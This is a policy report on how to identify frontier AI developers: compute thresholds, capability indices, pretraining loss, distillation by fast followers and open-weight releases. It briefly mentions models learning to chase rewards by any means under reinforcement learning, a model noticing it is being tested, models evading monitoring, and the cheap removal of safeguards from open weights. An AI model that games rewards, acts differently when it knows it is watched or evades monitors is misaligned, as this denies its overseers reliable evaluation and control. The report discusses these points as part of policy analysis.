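IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic described the figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The disclosure helps Anthropic argue for the lower threshold, so the company is not a neutral source. But McCandlish also expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

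### Why the same capability takes less compute

Developers keep finding better network designs, better training data and better ways to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much compute these improvements save. They first combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then related the score to training compute:

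capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and b is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same method, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. After a year of that progress, a developer can reach the same capability with the logarithm of compute lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. That reduces the compute needed by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

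At this rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute required falls below 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain. The table repeats these calculations for other rates in the paper.

| Yearly saving | Cost after one year (FLOP) | Cost after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall below 10^25 FLOP |
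|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 4-fold (from Llama 2 models) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold (from Llama 3.1 models) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The range is so wide mainly because k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each. The Llama 3.1 family gives a much lower k than the others, and so a much faster saving. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and trusted that result less, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They excluded distilled models. Using the central estimate for the next two years also assumes that progress continues at its past rate.

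The saving may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more. With made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it at 10^25 FLOP. If so, applying a sixfold average to every developer understates how quickly the leaders save compute and overstates how quickly a newcomer with few chips does. A newcomer also has to learn the better methods, which developers often keep secret, before it can save anything.

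Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between compute and capability, because it has added a lot of capability while using a fairly small share of a model's training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with developers' turn to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

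Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and training totals don't include it. By the rule of thumb of 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand tokens. If it writes a million tokens on a hard problem, it uses a thousand times as much compute and may solve it when a thousand tokens would not have been enough. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't capture the difference. Users can also have the model try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or connect it to software that gives it tools and a lasting memory.

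In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses illustrative figures to suggest that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it answers. Running such a model for many users still takes a lot of chips, which matters more for chip controls than for training thresholds. Ansari finds that neither the EU Act nor Executive Order 14110 attached any duty to the compute used in answering, and concludes that training thresholds are useful only as a first screen. A developer could also use such techniques deliberately to keep its training compute low and avoid regulation.

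### Changing the number

Officials can update the threshold, but a new number could be well out of date before it takes effect. In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months.

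California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then has to pass a bill. If that took two years, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 36-fold at the central rate. One advantage over the European procedure is that the department may recommend replacing the compute test altogether, whereas a delegated act that only changes the number keeps the test.

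No single compute threshold both covers the efficient frontier models and keeps the regulated group small. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover more of the efficient Claude models, but also many of the 103 to 306 models expected above that line by 2028. Raising it to 10^27 would keep the group small but miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's proposal partly avoids this trade-off by applying the lower threshold only to large developers. This exempts small companies with unremarkable models, but also any small newcomer with an excellent one.

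A compute threshold still gives the earliest warning of any measure, and it is fairly hard to cheat if inspectors can see the chip records. Its weakness is inaccuracy, which frequent updates can only partly fix.

### Using a capability index

A capability index directly measures what compute is supposed to predict. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch also uses for its index, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. If the two are equal, the model should score 50 percent. The expected score rises towards 100 percent as capability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as capability drops below it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests to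 link them.

An index measures capability more accurately than compute does for models that are efficient, distilled or trained heavily with reinforcement learning, but a single number can hide uneven abilities. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. A model that was exceptional only at biology might get a mediocre overall score.

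Small differences in score also mean little. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the top ten spanned about four months of progress. A rule covering every model within a year of the best would have easily included all ten, but under a rule covering only the top three, the choice of benchmarks would have largely determined which models qualified.

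An index can score only models that already exist, and the public version leaves out models that developers haven't released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's, which would let them test such models before release.

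Kaplan considers an index fairly hard to game. A developer that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie about the results, which an auditor could discover. But scores also depend on how testers run the model. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available configuration, so the results are not strictly comparable. A developer could similarly lower its score by limiting its model's reasoning time, unless the rules fixed the test conditions.

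### Using pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which developers can measure partway through building a model, before reinforcement learning begins. It measures how badly the model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next in a test text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity is another form of the same measure, e raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower values of both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

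Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, reaches a ceiling less quickly than ordinary benchmarks, and may indicate abilities that nobody has tested for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one of the measures used to set such limits. The post also quotes a member of the evaluation group METR, who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

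Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in return. Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models illustrate this. The losses below were published by OpenAI, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the capability index.

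| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The relationship between loss and capability may also be changing. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, without a similar acceleration in capability scores.

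Loss is also easy to game, in Kaplan's view. A developer could make its loss look worse without making the finished model worse by changing how it winds down the last part of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. A common limit would at least need a shared test text that no participant had trained on, because losses on different texts can't be compared. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, which other developers couldn't use as a shared test unless OpenAI released it to them.

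Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers that reached the limit might take a smaller pretrained model and apply far more reinforcement learning, which is a safety risk because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The sample is small, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score. An argument on OpenAI's side is that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well.

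The reinforcement learning point is the strongest of these because it rests on OpenAI's own numbers and applies to any definition of a frontier developer, regardless of which training method is safest. Loss provides a warning earlier than a capability index does but later than planned compute does, and on present evidence it can rank models in the wrong order. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

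Such a combination could work among developers that have agreed to share their figures. A newcomer has no reason to tell them its training compute or its loss, though anyone can measure the loss of a pretrained model with open weights. For a closed model, a capability index is the only one of these measures that outsiders can calculate without the developer's help, and only once the developer has given people access.

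## New entrants and fast followers

Frontier developers that want to know who is about to join them have to watch for hiring, fundraising, chip purchases and earlier models, because a newcomer may not announce its plans. How much notice these signs give depends on the kind of organisation.

A new entrant is a developer that reaches the frontier for the first time. It has to assemble nearly everything it needs, and it can hardly raise billions of dollars or hire hundreds of researchers in secret. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Anyone who followed its fundraising had about two years' notice before July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

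A fast follower reproduces frontier capability some months after the leaders, usually at lower cost, and its earlier models give advance warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the company had been aware of DeepSeek as China's likely strongest developer for over a year. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models of that standard. Moonshot released two stronger models by April 2026. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that its next model, Kimi K3, still came as a shock in July. Moonshot's earlier models had shown that it was approaching the frontier, but not how large an improvement its next model would be.

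Outsiders get the least warning when an organisation has the means to enter but has not yet chosen to, because it may already own the chips and employ the engineers for some other purpose. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, had bought thousands of AI chips for its trading business before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. Amazon, which designs AI chips and runs a huge cloud business, had the means to compete at the frontier long before it released its Ergo model in December 2026. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they cannot tell whether the owner will rent it out or train a model in it. Hiring sometimes reveals the decision. Meta had fallen behind by mid-2025, when it began recruiting researchers at very high salaries, and about nine months later it released a model close to the frontier.

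### What entry costs

In early 2025 many people came to believe that $6 million was enough to build a frontier model. They were thinking of DeepSeek's R1, which appeared that January, four months after OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

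(4 × 10^24) / (4 × 10^14) = 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 2.8 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The famous figure is reasonable for the final training run, but it excludes salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, based on outside estimates the company had not confirmed. Even at $10,000 each, those chips would have cost $500 million.

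Amodei also said that R1's cost fit the industry's usual trend, in which the price of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. R1 was cheaper than American models, but those models were six to 12 months older. The new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that, by Amodei's count, could build models at or near the frontier.

Experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies pay for, according to Epoch AI. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with comparatively small budgets. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two combined. Staff are also expensive. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays its junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000. A newcomer also needs good training data and, for reinforcement learning,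 large collections of tasks with reliable ways of checking the answers. Building these takes practical knowledge that developers seldom publish in full.

### How followers pay less

A follower at least knows that a capability is achievable. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about it. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, may have taken only a tenth of o1's compute, though this comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess at o1's compute. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them.

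Followers also develop their own cheaper methods. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese developers have turned to efficiency because they have fewer chips and less capital. But Epoch AI doubts that copying and ingenuity can make up for having a tenth of the compute. The leaders read the same papers and can also borrow from open-weight models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing.

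Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader's model gives better answers to train on. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the output of its own model, R1. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
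|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores almost a third lower on GPQA. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill to a small model much more easily than it can transfer broad knowledge.

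Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier capability several-fold, but not tenfold. Followers still have to do much of their own reinforcement learning, and leaders can withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers.

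### The distillation accusations

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes Chinese developers opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the company's restrictions and systematically collecting Claude's answers. All three leading American developers and the White House have made similar accusations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called the practice "IP theft". The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its models. Distillation also leaves the follower's own chips free for other work, because the American developer's data centres generate the data.

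DeepSeek has denied part of this. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Their answer does not address Anthropic's later accusation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that copying is unlikely to explain most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. It adds that most or all developers distil from their own models and from one another's.

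Some of the public evidence is weak. Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could pick up the name by accident because the web is full of Claude's writing. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports strong similarities between K3's language and Claude Fable's. Those similarities are harder to explain as an accident, because Fable had been public for only weeks when K3 came out, though different Claude models may write alike. Account records would be better evidence, but the accusers hold them, and Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret them because it wants Washington to restrict Chinese access to chips and models.

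### Who arrived in 2025 and 2026

Newcomers have reached similar scores on Epoch AI's index in very different ways. Epoch's compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the index scores have margins of error of several points.

| Model | Developer | Release | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
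| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155.1 | No estimate |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | No estimate |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 | No estimate |

Five months after Grok 4, a DeepSeek model scored within a point of it with roughly a hundredth of the compute. xAI had reached the frontier by buying chips, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models are inefficient for their size. The 10^26 compute threshold in the state laws would cover Grok 4 but neither of the Chinese models that scored about as well.

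Chinese developers made larger advances in the summer. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a worldwide ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks on its own, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Some of the followers are American. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Amazon's Ergo had matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on a new index after 177 days.

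### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of four to 14 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. However, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four.

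Other measurements from 2026 are similar. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In a September report, Mozilla estimated a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

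The latest figure is in points instead of months. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles the index from ten benchmarks. In October the model had scored 55 and ranked fourth, according to the firm's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, placed it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model is unlikely to have become worse in six weeks, so the firm has probably changed its tests, which would mean the two scores are not directly comparable.

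A single figure for the gap also leaves out large differences between subjects. Kimi K3 ranked first in website-building skill, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, including writing working attacks on software. That result matters far more than the website ranking to someone worried about cyberattacks.

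Developers can also choose flattering tests and conditions. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz notes that all of K3's scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than its rivals did. Mowshowitz suspects that K3 does better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and gives a median guess that it was six months behind overall. When CAISI examined DeepSeek V4, it included two benchmarks whose questions were not public, to guard against developers training for the test.

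Percentages are the least informative way to state the gap between US and Chinese models. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. If both countries' models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the percentage gap will be tiny however long the follower needs to catch up. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models such as Anthropic's strongest internal one, which is seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, a lead that would represent roughly six months of progress at the usual rate.

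### Why cheaper training helps both sides

Cheaper training does not necessarily let followers catch up with the leaders, as Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It has an *access effect*, where more organisations can afford to reach a given capability, and a *performance effect*, where each organisation can reach a higher capability with the compute it already has. The leaders also benefit from the performance effect, and because they have the most compute, they usually reach new capabilities first.

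Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^26. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold in a year, the follower can build a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, and the leader one that would have taken 6 × 10^27. The follower has closed most of the gap with the leader's old model, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

Ho and colleagues' capability formula, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of the delay. A tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points on their scale, and the frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year. The follower should therefore be a little over eight months behind, as long as both developers use equally good methods and increase their compute at the same rate. That is close to the measured gap, although distillation would shorten the delay and secret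 methods would lengthen it.

The members of a self-governing group will therefore probably see a dangerous capability in their own models before newcomers have it, but they will have only months to prepare defences. Their lead does not protect them if last year's level of capability is already dangerous.

### Would slowing the leaders help the followers?

A group that agrees to develop more slowly gives up some of its lead, and many people conclude that somebody else would then take over the frontier. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that this argument against American regulation was "absolutely correct". Amodei favoured widening the lead first, mainly through export controls on chips, so that a US with a two-year lead, for example, could use six months of it to make its models safe. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic still aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By September, *We Must Pace the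 Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was calling on developers to slow the growth of capabilities, when most measurements put the lead at well under a year.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods and models to steal. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds rivals up, because they quickly copy and distil what the leaders discover.

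How much a slowdown by the leaders holds back a follower depends on how far behind the follower is. While it trails by seven months, it can still learn from the leaders' existing models, so a pause would do little to stop it from closing the gap. Once it catches up, it has no better models to copy and must advance with its own smaller stock of chips. A slowdown would therefore probably shrink the leaders' lead but still delay when anyone reaches the next level of capability. The smaller lead will matter more to people who mainly fear losing to China, and the delay to people who mainly fear the technology.

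If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models as heavily as Anthropic believes, slowing the American frontier would slow them considerably too. American developers would lose their lead faster if most Chinese progress is independent, as the Asia Society article suggests.

The AI Futures Project does not claim that this effect would provide enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Two measures under discussion are much smaller, and neither would use up a seven-month lead. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full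 automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's decision in November to delay one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

### The compute advantage

Parrack (2026) gives a different answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, extra chips amount to extra researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is only roughly the square root of the compute advantage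 because adding researchers and experiments in parallel brings diminishing returns.

On this view, the US could use some of its lead for safety and then match China's pace with only a fraction of its own chips. It would also have far more compute left for running AI systems. If China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the US has eight and a half units left, 17 times China's remaining half unit. Parrack adds that a slower pace might have little downside anyway, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

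Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. First, China might pool its compute in one project while American companies stay divided. If four American developers equally shared compute totaling nine times China's, each would have 2.25 times China's pooled total and, by the same square-root rule, would do research about 1.5 times as fast as China. Second, export controls might fail while the US was slowing down, which would erode the ninefold advantage. Third, the US might misjudge the gap and fall behind by accident, which is a real danger when measurements of the gap differ by several months. Parrack also accepts that the lead in models means little if China can steal them, and that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

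The ninefold figure compares two countries, so it is no reassurance about newcomers in the US. If some American developers slowed down voluntarily, another company with access to the same chips could pass them. Amodei answered in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all Western companies, which a voluntary group cannot do.

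## Open-weight releases

Moonshot and xAI each had to train a model before they could compete with the leaders. When a developer publishes its weights, as Moonshot has, near-frontier capability spreads beyond that one organisation to everyone who downloads the model and has the hardware to run it, without their having to train anything.

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on 1 December 2026. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the model's most compressed version is 626 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and would take about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running it takes a server with several specialised chips, which a company can rent by the hour.

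Supporters and critics of open weights agree that a release is irreversible. Mistral, a French developer, stopped supporting its hosted version of Mistral 7B in March 2025, but systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* notes that people can still download the weights and run them under the original licence. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models can't have a kill switch, and that the bill covers only models that a company hosts.

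One developer's open-weight release makes a dangerous capability available even if every other developer holds back. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with such a capability, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. In the Turkish lagoon, by contrast, a member who let in a stranger admitted only one boat, which the other members could still chase away.

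### From developer to user

The developer of an open-weight model is usually easy to identify because it wants credit for the model. It can decide who gets the weights until it publishes them, but after that it can restrict their use only through its licence. Amazon and Mistral both wrote their own licences for their latest models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China found in a November report that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms do little to restrain criminals, though they can bind companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

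Hosts have more control if they run a model than if they only store it. Hugging Face can make people register before they download weights, or take a file down, but neither step affects copies elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models on Amazon's own chips and sells access, so Amazon knows who is paying and can close an account, much as the developer of a closed model can. A customer that Amazon turns away from Ergo can still download the weights and run them on other chips.

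Modifiers are harder to identify, because they can rename a model and build it into a product without mentioning where it came from. According to Particle News, Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, and it emerged only later that the system ran on Moonshot's Kimi. A modifier that sells access can still set rules for its customers, but one that publishes its altered weights, possibly with the safeguards removed, lets others modify and release the model in turn. The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

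The original developer of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the people who use it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and an assistant built on them handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba could know that Airbnb used Qwen because Airbnb's chief executive had praised it publicly, but Airbnb had no customer account that Alibaba could close.

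### The open models of late 2026

The strongest open-weight models now include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Amazon (2026) compared them with closed models when it released Ergo. The table gives scores out of 100 on two public tests, DeepSWE (programming) and Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work), and on two private task sets that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data.

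| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
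| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

On DeepSWE, the open-weight model Kimi beats every closed model in the comparison. On very long tasks, the closed models score two to three and a half times as high as Ergo, the highest-scoring open model. Results on long tasks are probably better evidence of whether a model could do research on its own, so the DeepSWE result alone would be a poor guide to how close the open models are to the closed ones.

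Ergo does better against Kimi on Amazon's private tasks than on public tests. This may be because nobody could train on the private tasks, or because they resemble the work that Amazon trained Ergo to do. Neither explains the large lead that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have on the same tasks. But Ergo beats OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3 on the software tasks and 7.3 on the very long ones. That fits the usual estimates that open models trail closed ones by some months.

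Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its charts compare it with Kimi K3 and omit the improved K3.1 Pro, released only days earlier. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another programming test, where Amazon measured 30.1 percent.

The gap may be smaller in cyberattacks than on long tasks. The House chairmen cite a September report by an American developer they don't name that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits by itself. The developer rated the model at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in alarm about Chinese models, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

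### Adoption by American firms

The House chairmen found that American firms, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive. They compared this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

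The three companies they studied illustrate how firms use these models, but can't establish how common the practice is. The Huawei comparison is also imperfect, because a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Beijing can't switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, but it could stop Chinese developers from publishing the next version, and the chairmen say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies that relied on new versions would then have to find another supplier or keep using an ageing model. A model could also behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and this risk doesn't depend on Beijing's continued involvement.

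### Does downloading a model make a firm a frontier developer?

People who worry about open weights sometimes confuse the claim that having the weights lets someone use near-frontier capability with the claim that it makes them a frontier developer.

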